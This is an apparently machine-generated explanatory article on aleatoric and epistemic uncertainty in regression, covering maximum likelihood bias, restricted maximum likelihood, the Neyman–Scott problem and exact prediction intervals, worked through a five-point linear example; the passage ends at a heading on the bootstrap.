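# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in regression: what maximum likelihood estimates and what it leaves out

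## Two sources of error in a regression prediction

Regression estimates how a numerical outcome depends on one or more inputs. It usually produces a formula that predicts the outcome from the inputs. For example, a formula might predict the mass of the black hole at the center of a galaxy from the speeds of the stars around it, or use the pixels of a photograph to predict how far away an object is. These predictions can be wrong for two reasons. First, outcomes vary even between cases with the same inputs, so no formula that uses only those inputs can predict every outcome exactly. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Second, the formula is estimated from limited data, which leaves some doubt about whether it is the right one. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty.

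Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a regression, estimates how much the outcomes vary. That estimate alone does not show how far off the formula may be.

### The model, the curve and the next observation

Most regression models split an observation into a systematic part and a random part:

y = f(x; w) + ε

Here x is the input and y the observed outcome. The analyst chooses the general shape of the function f, and w stands for its adjustable parameters, which machine-learning researchers often call weights. For a straight line, f(x; w) = w₀ + w₁x, so w holds an intercept w₀ and a slope w₁. The function can also be a polynomial or a neural network, with more parameters. The last term, ε, is the noise, which is the difference between a single observation and the curve. It can come from the instrument or from real differences between cases that x does not record. *Statistical Machine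 Learning for Astronomy* (Ting, 2026) gives examples of both, such as errors in subtracting the glow of the sky from a spectrum and the varied histories of galaxies with the same mass.

The most common assumption is that the noise is Gaussian, with mean zero and variance σ². Observations then scatter symmetrically around the curve, with about two thirds of them within σ of it and about 95 percent within 2σ. In the simplest version, σ² is the same at every x.

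Predicting the curve is different from predicting a new observation. The curve f(x; w) gives the average outcome at x, and a large enough experiment could determine that average to any desired precision. A single new measurement at x will still differ from the average by its own random noise, however well one knows the curve. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) accordingly separates inference uncertainty, which concerns parameters and functions, from predictive uncertainty, which concerns future observations. It also notes that one can check whether a new observation falls inside a prediction interval, but cannot check an estimate of the parameters in the same way because their true values are never observed.

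The Gaussian assumption attaches a probability density to every possible observation:

p(y | x, w, σ²) = (1 / √(2πσ²)) · exp( −(y − f(x; w))² / (2σ²) )

The density is highest on the curve and falls off with the squared distance from it. If the observations are independent, the density of the whole data set is the product of their individual densities. When the data are held fixed at their observed values and the parameters vary, this product is called the likelihood. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of parameter values that maximizes it.

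The expression depends on w only through the squared distances between the observations and the curve, which enter with a minus sign. The w that maximizes the likelihood is therefore the one that minimizes the sum of these squared distances. When the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, maximum likelihood gives the same curve as ordinary least squares.

### Five points and a line

A data set small enough to check by hand has five inputs, evenly spaced, with one observation at each.

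| x | observed y | fitted line | residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.3 | 0.54 | −0.24 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.46 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.92 | 0.08 |

For N points, the least-squares slope is (NΣxy − Σx·Σy) / (NΣx² − (Σx)²). Here N = 5, Σx = 0, Σy = 5.0, Σxy = 4.6 and Σx² = 10, so the slope is 23/50 = 0.46. Because the inputs average to zero, the intercept is the mean of the outcomes, 1.0. The fitted line is 1.0 + 0.46x.

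The last column of the table holds the residuals, the vertical distances from the fitted line to the observations. They resemble the noise values ε but are not the same, because ε is the vertical distance from the true line, which is unknown.

The formula gives a prediction of 1.0 at x = 0 and 5.6 at x = 10. The second prediction is more doubtful, but you can't tell that from the arithmetic.

The model assumes the same noise variance σ² everywhere, so new observations at x = 10 should scatter around the true line about as widely as those at x = 0. Judging by the residuals, the scatter is roughly 0.2 in either direction.

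The position of the true line is also uncertain. Two other lines with intercept 1.0, one with slope 0.40 and the other with slope 0.52, have no residual larger than 0.3 on the five observations. Each has a sum of squared residuals of 0.180, against 0.144 for the fitted line. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the likelihood of each is about 0.64 times that of the fitted line, which is little reason to rule out either. Both lines predict 1.0 at x = 0, but at x = 10 the first predicts 5.0 and the second 6.2.

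The height of the line at x = 0 is also uncertain, since a slightly higher or lower line would still pass among the points. But this uncertainty is small because there are observations on both sides of x = 0. An error in the slope shifts the prediction more the further x is from the middle of the data, and x = 10 is five times as far out as the last observation. The prediction at x = 10 also assumes that the relation stays straight beyond the data, which we cannot test with five points between −2 and 2.

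### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the outcome that would remain even if we knew the true conditional distribution of y given x. In the example, it is the scatter around the true line, measured by the noise variance σ². Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true distribution. It includes doubt about the slope and intercept, and about whether the true relationship is linear or the noise Gaussian. Parameter uncertainty is the part of epistemic uncertainty that concerns the parameter values within a chosen model.

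Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given x under the true distribution, and count everything else that makes a prediction uncertain as epistemic.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds on both. A dictionary settles the meaning of the word, but even the best model of the coin toss gives only probabilities. They also borrow an example from Kull and Flach's 2014 work on the reliability of predicted probabilities. A weather forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or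 she may estimate it at 20 percent from so little data that the estimate is itself in doubt.

Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data from the same source. If the experimenter behind the five points repeated every measurement a hundred times, the typical error in the slope and the intercept would fall to about a tenth of its present size, and at most one of the rival lines with slopes 0.40 and 0.52 could remain plausible. The extra data would improve the estimate of σ² but would not reduce σ² itself, so new observations would scatter around the line as widely as before.

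The words "from the same source" matter because information of a new kind can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, gives the example of measuring additional features and adding them to x. If some of the scatter in the five points came from the temperature of the laboratory, adding a thermometer reading to x would let f predict that part of the scatter. However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise as aleatoric uncertainty falls.

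Distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is useful when one can decline to predict, postpone a decision, or choose which data to collect next. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that someone who must act immediately may not need the distinction, since only the total uncertainty affects the choice. On choosing data, Gruber and colleagues cite experiments by Nguyen and colleagues in which a learning algorithm selected cases with high epistemic uncertainty for labeling. This worked better than selecting cases at random or by entropy, a measure of overall unpredictability. Labeling cases with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

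### The law of total variance

Variances give the split an exact form. Suppose that after seeing the data, D, one has a probability distribution over the parameters instead of a single best value. Each candidate w, which here includes the noise variance, implies its own mean and its own noise variance at x. A standard identity of probability theory, the law of total variance, then gives the variance of a new observation:

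Var(y | x, D) = E[ Var(y | x, w) ] + Var( E[ y | x, w ] )

The outer E and Var are taken over the candidate values of w, each weighted by its probability given the data. The total variance is the average of the noise variances plus the variance of the means. Haußmann and colleagues call the average of the noise variances aleatoric and the variance of the means epistemic, which is the common reading.

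For example, suppose the two rival lines each have probability one half and a noise variance of 0.04. At x = 0 both means are 1.0, so the total variance is just the noise variance, 0.04. At x = 10 the means are 5.0 and 6.2. Each is 0.6 from their average of 5.6, so the variance of the means is 0.36 and the total variance is 0.40. Two lines are a simplification of a distribution over all possible lines, and with more candidates the means would also differ a little at x = 0. The noise variance would still be the same at both inputs, and nearly all the extra variance at x = 10 would still come from uncertainty about the line.

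The average of the noise variances depends on the candidates, so it is an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty and can be wrong if they are wrong. The variance of the means measures only how much the candidates' means differ from one another. If every candidate is a straight line, uncertainty about whether the true relationship is a straight line adds nothing to the total. With a single best-fit line, there is only one mean at each x, so the variance of the means is zero everywhere.

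### Where the terms come from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (*It's all in your head*, 2026). Both ideas are about as old as probability theory. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find both kinds of uncertainty in the work of Blaise Pascal. With Pierre de Fermat, he worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, where the outcome could differ each time the game was played. Shortly afterwards he treated belief in God as a wager, where the uncertainty is about a fact that either holds or does not.

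Gruber and colleagues trace the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" from Ian Hacking's 1975 account of the early history of probability, which describes an aleatoric notion (stable frequencies) and an epistemic one (degrees of belief), to their later use for uncertainty in modelling by Hora in 1996 and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in 2009. Earthquake engineers also adopted the terms. One committee on seismic hazard made treating the two uncertainties separately a basic part of its method, but the panel that reviewed its work in *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press) found the classification ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic.

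In machine learning, Senge and colleagues used the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in 2014 for medical decisions. It became popular a few years later, largely through the work of Yarin Gal and his co-authors. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) trained neural networks to estimate either distance or object type at every pixel of an image. They described aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, such as sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty in the model's parameters, which enough data can eliminate. In their 2021 survey in *Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman also included doubt about the choice of model in epistemic uncertainty.

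According to Gruber and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty originally included uncertainty about the correct type of model. As neural networks grew more flexible, researchers came to assume that a network could represent the true function, which left only its parameters to find. The working definition above keeps the older, broader meaning.

The physicist's terms "statistical" and "systematic" do not correspond to aleatoric and epistemic, although Hüllermeier and Waegeman offer them as other names. Haußmann and colleagues warn against this translation, and the five points show why. The error in the fitted slope is statistical in the physicist's sense, since it comes from having few observations and shrinks as more are added, but it is epistemic by the definitions used here.

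Researchers also disagree about the definitions themselves. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) call the existing discussion incoherent in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, because the same two words stand for several distinct quantities. The working definitions used here are clear enough to calculate with for a straight line with Gaussian noise.

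## How maximum likelihood estimates the noise variance

The least-squares line through the five points, 1.0 + 0.46x, can be fitted without knowing the noise variance σ². But predicting the spread of new observations requires σ², which sets the width of the Gaussian around the line. Maximum likelihood treats σ² as another unknown parameter and chooses the value that gives the observed data the highest density.

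### The log-likelihood and its maximum

The logarithm of the likelihood is easier to work with than the likelihood itself, because it is a sum and peaks at the same parameter values. For N observations and a curve with p coefficients it is

ln L(w, σ²) = −(N/2) ln(2π) − (N/2) ln σ² − RSS(w) / (2σ²)

RSS(w) is the residual sum of squares, Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))², for the curve with coefficients w.

Because the least-squares curve is the best one for every σ², the joint maximum is easy to find, as Ting points out. One fits the curve first, then holds it fixed and chooses σ². From here on, RSS without an argument means the value for the fitted curve. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives

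−N/(2σ²) + RSS/(2σ⁴) = 0, and therefore σ²_ML = RSS/N

The maximum likelihood estimate of the noise variance is the average squared residual. The five squared residuals are 0.0144, 0.0576, 0.0400, 0.0256 and 0.0064, which add up to 0.144. So σ²_ML = 0.144/5 = 0.0288, a standard deviation of 0.17.

The two terms that contain σ² pull in opposite directions, as a few trial values show:

| σ² | −(N/2) ln σ² | −RSS/(2σ²) | likelihood relative to the maximum |
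|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0100 | 11.51 | −7.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.0288 | 8.87 | −2.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.0480 | 7.59 | −1.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.1000 | 5.76 | −0.72 | 0.26 |

A narrow Gaussian has high density near its mean but almost none a few standard deviations away. With σ² = 0.01, the observation at x = −1 lies 2.4 standard deviations from the line, and the likelihood is low. With σ² = 0.1, all five observations lie within one standard deviation, but the density is spread over a much wider range than the data occupy. The likelihood falls more slowly when σ² is above the maximum likelihood estimate than when it is below.

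Maximum likelihood estimates the noise variance using only the distances between the observations and the fitted curve, whatever their cause. If the model fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the noise estimate also includes the misfit.

### Why the estimate is too small

The noise variance concerns distances from the true line, but the fitted line is by construction the line closest to these particular observations. For any line a + bx, the sum of squared distances to the five points is

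Σ(yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)² = 0.144 + 5(a − 1.0)² + 10(b − 0.46)²

The 5 is the number of points and the 10 is Σx². If the true line has intercept 1.0 and slope 0.40, the squares of the five noise values add up to 0.180. The squared residuals from the fitted line add up to 0.144, which is 0.036 less, because the line was chosen to fit these observations as closely as possible. If the true line differs at all from the fitted one, the sum of the squared noise values is larger than 0.144.

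We can find how much larger it is on average by considering many repetitions of the experiment at the same inputs. The five squared noise values add up to 5σ² on average. The error in the fitted intercept is the mean of the five noise values, which has variance σ²/5, so the intercept term averages 5 · σ²/5 = σ². The error in the slope is Σxᵢεᵢ/10, which has variance σ²/10, so the slope term also averages σ². Subtracting both terms from 5σ² leaves an average RSS of 3σ².

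The same count works for any number of coefficients. *Linear Models for Regression*, a chapter of Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, describes least squares geometrically. The N outcomes form a single vector in N-dimensional space. The fitted values that a linear model with p coefficients can produce make up a p-dimensional subspace, and least squares picks the point of that subspace closest to the data, by orthogonal projection. The noise has a component in each of the N directions, with mean square σ². The p components inside the subspace become errors in the fitted curve, and only the other N − p remain in the residuals. On average, then,

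E[RSS] = (N − p)σ² and E[σ²_ML] = ((N − p)/N) σ²

For a line through five points the factor is 3/5, so the maximum likelihood estimate is on average 40 percent too low. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by the degrees of freedom, N − p, removes the bias and gives 0.144/3 = 0.048.

In *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), MacKay attributes the two standard deviation buttons on a pocket calculator, σ_N and σ_{N−1}, to the same effect. He notes that people often ignore the difference, but that it becomes essential when a model has about as many free parameters as data points. On average, maximum likelihood underestimates the noise variance by 0.2 percent for a line fitted to 1,000 points, and by half for a curve with 50 coefficients fitted to 100 points.

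An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single experiment. With three degrees of freedom, the 95 percent confidence interval for σ² in the example runs from about 0.015 to 0.67. The correction from 0.0288 to 0.048 is small by comparison, but it matters because it removes a systematic error that would remain even after averaging the maximum likelihood estimates from many small experiments.

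### Integrating over the line

Dividing by N − p can look like a repair made after the fact, but it also follows from the likelihood if one treats the coefficients differently. Bishop and Qazaz (1996), in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, show this for the simplest case, N numbers z₁, …, z_N from a Gaussian whose mean μ and variance σ² are both unknown. Let z̄ be the average of the numbers and S the sum of their squared distances from z̄. The likelihood is

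L(μ, σ²) = (2πσ²)^(−N/2) · exp( −[S + N(μ − z̄)²] / (2σ²) )

Its joint maximum is at μ = z̄ and σ² = S/N, the biased estimate. To estimate σ² alone, Bishop and Qazaz integrate over μ instead, with a flat prior, which gives every value of μ the same weight in advance. As a function of μ, the likelihood is a bell curve of width σ/√N, and the area under it adds a factor √(2πσ²/N). The result is a function of σ² only:

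L(σ²) ∝ (σ²)^(−(N−1)/2) · exp( −S/(2σ²) )

This marginal likelihood peaks at S/(N − 1), which is unbiased.

The difference comes from the added factor, which grows with σ. When the noise is large, a wide range of means fits the data almost equally well, and the integral includes all of them. The joint maximum uses only the best mean at each σ², so the width of that range doesn't affect it. Bishop and Qazaz plot the likelihood for four draws from a Gaussian with variance 1. The contours spread out toward larger variances, and the marginal likelihood peaks at a higher variance than the slice at μ = z̄.

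For the five points, integrating the likelihood over the intercept and the slope likewise multiplies it by a factor proportional to σ for each. This changes the power of σ² from −5/2 to −3/2 and moves the peak from 0.144/5 to 0.144/3. With p coefficients, the peak is at RSS/(N − p).

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) reaches this result without a prior. It replaces the data with combinations of observations in which the coefficients cancel, then maximizes the likelihood of those combinations. For a straight line and evenly spaced inputs, second differences such as y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃ work because they are zero for any straight line, which leaves only the noise. The five observations give three second differences, 0.8, −0.8 and 0.6. Neighboring differences are correlated because they share observations. When the likelihood accounts for this, its maximum is again at σ² = 0.048. REML also covers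 models with several variances, such as one between patients and another between repeated measurements of the same patient.

When σ² is the quantity of interest, statisticians call the coefficients nuisance parameters. One can profile them, which means replacing them with their best values at each σ², or marginalize them, which means integrating over them. Cousins and Wasserman (2024), in *PHYSTAT Informal Review*, note that the two approaches agree in large samples when the model is regular and has a fixed number of parameters. In linear regression, the profile and marginal likelihoods for σ² differ by a factor proportional to (σ²)^(p/2), which hardly moves the peak when N is much larger than p.

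MacKay says the correction comes from the integration, not from the prior on the parameters, which is flat in his example. However, a different prior can undo it. *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning errata and additional comments* (2011) describes a prior in which the spread of the mean is proportional to the noise standard deviation. Combined with a common approximation to the posterior, this prior gives the biased estimate again. This is probably because its density contains a factor 1/σ, which cancels the σ from integrating over μ above.

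In MacKay's analysis, a prior that favors some coefficient values over others changes the divisor to N − γ, where γ is the effective number of coefficients that the data determine. A coefficient adds nearly 1 to γ if the data determine its value and nearly 0 if the prior does, because a coefficient set by the prior cannot fit the noise.

### A curve through every point

Adding coefficients to a least-squares fit can never increase RSS. Polynomials of rising degree, fitted to the five points, show where this leads:

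| curve | p | RSS | RSS/N | RSS/(N − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | 2 | 0.144 | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| quadratic | 3 | 0.133 | 0.027 | 0.066 |
| cubic | 4 | 0.129 | 0.026 | 0.129 |
| quartic | 5 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The quartic has five coefficients and passes through all five points, so every residual is zero and the likelihood grows without limit as σ² approaches zero. Taken literally, the fitted model predicts that a repeat measurement at x = 0 will be exactly 1.2. The corrected formula gives 0/0, which is a better answer because no observations are left over to estimate the noise. The corrected estimate is already erratic for the cubic, where it rests on a single degree of freedom.

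If the noise variance can change with x, maximum likelihood can drive the estimated variance to zero at a single observation that the curve passes through, as Bishop and Qazaz point out. They tested the effect on 100 simulated data sets of 10 points each, fitting curves with five coefficients to data from a sine wave with added noise. Maximum likelihood systematically underestimated the noise. When they scored each fit on the other 99 data sets, the average log-likelihood per point was −17.1 for maximum likelihood, even after they left out the most extreme failures, and −1.38 for a method that integrated over the curve's coefficients. Low scores in such a test come mostly from points where the model predicts almost no noise but the new observation falls away from the curve.

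### The Neyman–Scott problem

In the examples so far, more data would shrink the bias, because N grows while p stays fixed. *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations* (Neyman and Scott, 1948) describes a problem, now called the Neyman–Scott problem, in which more data does not shrink the bias.

Suppose a laboratory weighs each of n objects twice on the same balance. The objects have different true weights, μ₁ to μₙ, and the balance has the same noise variance σ² every time. The laboratory wants to know σ².

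The maximum likelihood estimate of each weight is the average of its two readings. If the readings for object i differ by dᵢ, each lies dᵢ/2 from their average, so the pair contributes dᵢ²/2 to RSS. There are 2n readings in all, which gives

σ²_ML = Σdᵢ² / (4n)

The difference between two independent readings has variance 2σ², so dᵢ² averages 2σ² and the estimate averages σ²/2. If the true noise variance is 0.04, the estimate converges to 0.02 as the number of objects grows. Statisticians call such an estimator inconsistent because it does not converge to the true value.

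The bias factor (N − p)/N explains the result. Each new object adds two readings and one parameter, so N = 2n, p = n, and the factor stays at one half. However many objects the laboratory weighs, it has only two readings from which to estimate each weight. Dividing RSS by N − p instead of N gives Σdᵢ²/(2n), which converges to σ². Maximizing the likelihood after integrating over all n weights with a flat prior also gives an estimate that converges to σ².

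People disagree about what the example proves. The blog post *The Neyman-Scott ‘Paradox’* (2016) uses it to illustrate the superiority of Bayesian methods. Aris Spanos argues in *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) that the problem is an ill-defined statistical model, and that maximum likelihood gives a consistent estimate once the model is recast. One recasting that works is to model only the differences dᵢ, in which the weights cancel. But that is restricted maximum likelihood again, so the dispute seems to be largely about whether to call the remedy a new model or a new method.

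Integrating over the weights helps only if the prior does not cancel its effect. The Jeffreys prior, a standard default derived from the likelihood, contains a factor of 1/σ for each of the n weights in this problem. These cancel the factors of σ that integration produces, so the peak of the marginal likelihood weighted by this prior again tends to half the true variance.

### The missing variance is parameter uncertainty

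On average, the maximum likelihood estimate falls below σ² by pσ²/N, which equals the variance of the fitted curve around the true one, averaged over the observed inputs. In the five-point example, the corrected estimate exceeds the maximum likelihood estimate by 0.048 − 0.0288 = 0.0192, which is also the estimated variance of the fitted line, averaged over the five inputs. The maximum likelihood estimate is too low because it is computed as if the fitted line were the true line, which would make this variance zero.

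Dividing by N − p corrects the estimate of the noise, but the estimate still doesn't measure how well the line is known. The model uses the same variance, 0.048, at every x. A prediction band of two standard deviations therefore extends about 0.44 on either side of the fitted line at both x = 0 and x = 10, even though the lines with slopes 0.40 and 0.52 are 1.2 apart at x = 10.

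## Why the best fit carries no measure of its own uncertainty

Maximum likelihood reduces the five observations to three numbers: an intercept of 1.0, a slope of 0.46 and a noise variance of 0.0288. The likelihood is highest at these values. How well the data determine the slope depends on how quickly the likelihood falls as the slope moves away from 0.46. The faster it falls, the fewer other slopes are compatible with the data. The three estimates give the location of the likelihood's peak but not its width, which measures the uncertainty.

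### The same estimate from a hundred times the data

Suppose a second experimenter takes 100 independent readings at each of the same five inputs. By coincidence, every reading at x = −2 is 0.2, every reading at x = −1 is 0.3, and so on through the table. Her 500 observations are the original five values repeated 100 times.

Her maximum likelihood estimates are the same as before. Because the inputs average to zero, the slope is Σxy/Σx² and the intercept is the mean outcome. Both sums in the slope grow by a factor of 100, so their ratio stays at 0.46, and the mean outcome is still 1.0. The residual sum of squares rises from 0.144 to 14.4, but it is now divided by 500 instead of 5, so the estimated noise variance is still 0.0288.

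Her standard errors are very different. The standard error of an estimate is its typical error over many repetitions of the experiment. It is √(σ²/Σx²) for the slope and √(σ²/N) for the intercept. In both formulas, she replaces σ² with the corrected estimate s² = RSS/(N − 2).

| | 5 observations | 500 observations |
|---|---|---|
| intercept | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| slope | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| σ²_ML | 0.0288 | 0.0288 |
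| s² | 0.0480 | 0.0289 |
| standard error of the intercept | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| standard error of the slope | 0.069 | 0.005 |

Most of the drop comes from Σx², which rises from 10 to 1,000 and makes the standard errors ten times smaller. The rest comes from s², because the correction for degrees of freedom hardly matters with 500 observations.

This proves that the peak's location does not determine its width. A formula that used only the three estimates would give both experimenters the same standard error, but the correct values are 0.069 and 0.005. Calculating a standard error also requires the number of observations and the inputs at which they were made, which the estimates do not contain.

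The likelihood functions of the two experiments do differ. Because the observations are independent, the likelihood for the 500 observations is the likelihood for the five raised to the power of 100. Its maximum is in the same place, but its peak is much narrower. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the line with slope 0.40 has 0.64 times the likelihood of the fitted line on five observations, and about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ times on 500.

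The coincidence only simplifies the arithmetic. Any 500 readings at these inputs with the same fitted line and average squared residual would give the same three estimates and the same small standard errors.

Campbell and Lele (2013), in *An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning*, use the same thought experiment as a computing method. They imagine K people who repeat an experiment and by chance all obtain identical data. As K grows, the Bayesian posterior for the combined data concentrates around the maximum likelihood estimate, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Because copying a data set adds no information, this variance must be multiplied by K to give the variance of the estimate from the real data. An analyst who accidentally duplicated the rows of a spreadsheet 100 times would also get a standard error of 0.005, which would be wrong because the formula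 assumes that the observations are independent.

### What plug-in prediction costs

A plug-in prediction treats the estimated parameters as if they were the true ones. For a Gaussian model, the nominal 95 percent interval is ŷ ± 1.96 σ_ML, where ŷ is the height of the fitted line at x. In the example, this interval extends 0.33 above and below the line at every x for both experimenters.

To find how often such an interval contains a new observation, start with the prediction error:

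y_new − ŷ = ε_new − (error in the intercept) − x · (error in the slope)

The three terms are uncorrelated, the last two because the inputs average to zero. Their variances therefore add up to

σ²(1 + 1/5 + x²/10)

The variance of the prediction error is 1.2σ² at x = 0 and 11.2σ² at x = 10. The prediction error divided by its estimated standard deviation, s√(1 + 1/5 + x²/10), follows Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavier tails than the Gaussian because s is an uncertain estimate of σ.

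Since σ_ML = s√(3/5), or 0.775s, the new observation falls inside the plug-in interval when this t value lies within ±1.96 × 0.775/√(1 + 1/5 + x²/10). At x = 0 the limits are ±1.39, and a t variable with 3 degrees of freedom falls within them 74 percent of the time. At x = 10 the limits are ±0.45, and the figure drops to 32 percent. These percentages are averages over repetitions of the whole experiment, with a new line fitted each time.

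The nominal 95 percent interval misses about a quarter of new observations in the middle of the data and about two thirds of them at x = 10, where it runs from 5.27 to 5.93. The two rival lines predict 5.0 and 6.2 there, both outside the interval.

With more data the problem shrinks, though more slowly far from the data:

| observations (spread evenly over the five inputs) | coverage at x = 0 | coverage at x = 10 |
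|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 32% |
| 50 | 94% | 82% |
| 500 | 95% | 94% |

Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, give the general rule that, under regularity conditions, the coverage error of a plug-in interval is of order 1/n for n observations. At x = 10, the shortfall is about 13 percentage points with 50 observations and 1.3 with 500.

The rule has exceptions, in which plug-in intervals stay wrong however large the sample. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) proves this for within-sample prediction, such as using the failures so far in a group of machines to predict how many more of them will fail next year. With n machines, chance alone makes the number of failures vary by an amount proportional to √n. The error in the estimated failure probability is proportional to 1/√n, so multiplying the estimate by n machines gives an error that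 is also proportional to √n. Parameter uncertainty therefore never becomes small relative to the noise.

In less extreme cases, leaving out parameter uncertainty can narrow the intervals only slightly and still change the estimated risk substantially. Lazic and Williams (2021), in *Quantifying sources of uncertainty in drug discovery predictions with probabilistic models*, simulated a relationship between an assay result and a clinical outcome in which higher values meant greater toxicity. They fitted a quadratic curve to about a dozen compounds. Ignoring parameter uncertainty made the 95 percent intervals about 7 percent narrower. For a compound with an assay result of 0.5, in the middle of the data, the probability of an outcome above the danger level of 1.2 was 5.9 percent with parameter uncertainty and 4.3 percent without it. The small change in width cut the estimated risk by more than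 a quarter because the danger level lay in the tail of the distribution.

### The curvature of the log-likelihood

Textbooks and reviews seem to give conflicting descriptions of maximum likelihood. Dai, Adhikari and Wen (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*, write that it gives a point estimate of the parameters, so a model trained by maximum likelihood alone does not directly provide predictive uncertainty. Gezerlis and Williams (2022), in *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis*, object to textbooks that treat the maximum as if it were the truth. They show that, in a simulated data set of 50 points, the likelihood is higher at the estimate than at the true parameters. But they also say the method itself indicates how far to trust its estimate, and they give a formula for the variances next to the one for the parameters.

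That formula comes from the shape of the log-likelihood around its maximum. In the five-point example, with the intercept at 1.0 and σ² held fixed, the log-likelihood as a function of the slope w₁ is

ln L(w₁) = constant − 10(w₁ − 0.46)² / (2σ²)

The log-likelihood is a parabola in the slope that opens downward. Its second derivative is −10/σ², whose magnitude measures how sharply the curve bends at the peak. The inverse of that magnitude, σ²/10, is the variance of the slope estimate. Moving the slope one standard error from the peak lowers the log-likelihood by one half, which multiplies the likelihood by 0.61. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.063. The line with slope 0.40 is about one standard error from the peak, so its relative likelihood is close to 0.61.

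The Fisher information, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1922, is the expected value of this curvature. *Topics in Estimation of Quantum Channels* (2010) gives two of its properties. The information in n independent observations from the same distribution is n times the information in one. In large samples, under mild conditions, the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately Gaussian around the true value, with a variance equal to the inverse of the total information. For several parameters, the information is a matrix, and the diagonal of its inverse gives the variances.

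The likelihood function contains a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, but an analyst who keeps only the location of the maximum discards that measure. According to Lazic and Williams, most machine learning methods do this when they predict from a single best value of each parameter.

The curvature method still relies on a large sample, and here there are only five observations. The slope's variance depends on σ², which is unknown, and substituting σ²_ML gives a standard error of 0.054 instead of 0.069. An interval extending 1.96 of these standard errors on each side of the estimate contains the true slope only 77 percent of the time.

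The approximation is worse for the noise variance because it fits a symmetric parabola to an asymmetric log-likelihood. The curvature in the σ² direction gives σ²_ML a standard error of σ²√(2/N), or 0.018, and so a 95 percent interval from −0.007 to 0.065, even though a variance cannot be negative. The exact interval runs from 0.015 to 0.67.

Sometimes the likelihood has no curvature in some direction. Campbell and Lele studied a model of nylon production in which two parameters describe how a reaction depends on temperature and water. In one region of parameter space, the term containing them is practically zero at every temperature in the experiment, so changing them there does not change the fit. With up to 1,000 copies of the data, the posterior for these two parameters still depended on the prior, while the results for four other reaction parameters agreed across priors. An optimizer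 started in this region would still return a number for each of the two, with no sign that the numbers were arbitrary.

### The exact prediction interval

For a straight line with Gaussian noise there is no need for a large-sample approximation. The t distribution that gave the coverage of the plug-in interval also shows how to repair it. With 3 degrees of freedom, a t variable lies between −3.18 and 3.18 with probability 95 percent, so the interval

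ŷ ± 3.18 · s · √(1 + 1/5 + x²/10)

contains a new observation with probability 95 percent at every x, whatever the true intercept, slope and noise variance are. Under the root, the 1 stands for the noise in the new observation, the 1/5 for the uncertainty in the intercept and x²/10 for the uncertainty in the slope.

Tian and colleagues describe the general principle, which is to find a quantity that combines the data with the future observation and whose distribution does not depend on any unknown parameter. Statisticians call this a pivotal quantity. Tian and colleagues trace the interval for a new observation from a Gaussian distribution to Fisher in 1935. The name "prediction interval" seems to come from Proschan, who derived the same interval in 1953 and pointed out that "confidence interval" usually refers to parameters.

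The exact interval differs from the plug-in interval in three ways. It uses s instead of σ_ML, t limits instead of Gaussian ones, and a width that grows with the distance from the data. Making these changes one at a time shows what each contributes:

| half-width | at x = 0 | coverage | at x = 10 | coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 σ_ML | 0.33 | 74% | 0.33 | 32% |
| 1.96 s | 0.43 | 83% | 0.43 | 40% |
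| 3.18 s | 0.70 | 94% | 0.70 | 59% |
| 3.18 s √(1 + 1/5 + x²/10) | 0.76 | 95% | 2.33 | 95% |

In the middle of the data, a better treatment of the noise variance corrects nearly all of the error in the interval. At x = 10, the interval is still far too narrow after this correction, and the half-width has to rise from 0.33 to 2.33. The exact interval there runs from 3.27 to 7.93. Uncertainty about the line accounts for 10.2 of the 11.2 units of variance, and noise accounts for the remaining one.

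The 95 percent probability still depends on the model being right, including its assumption that the relationship stays linear out to x = 10.

### The bootstrap

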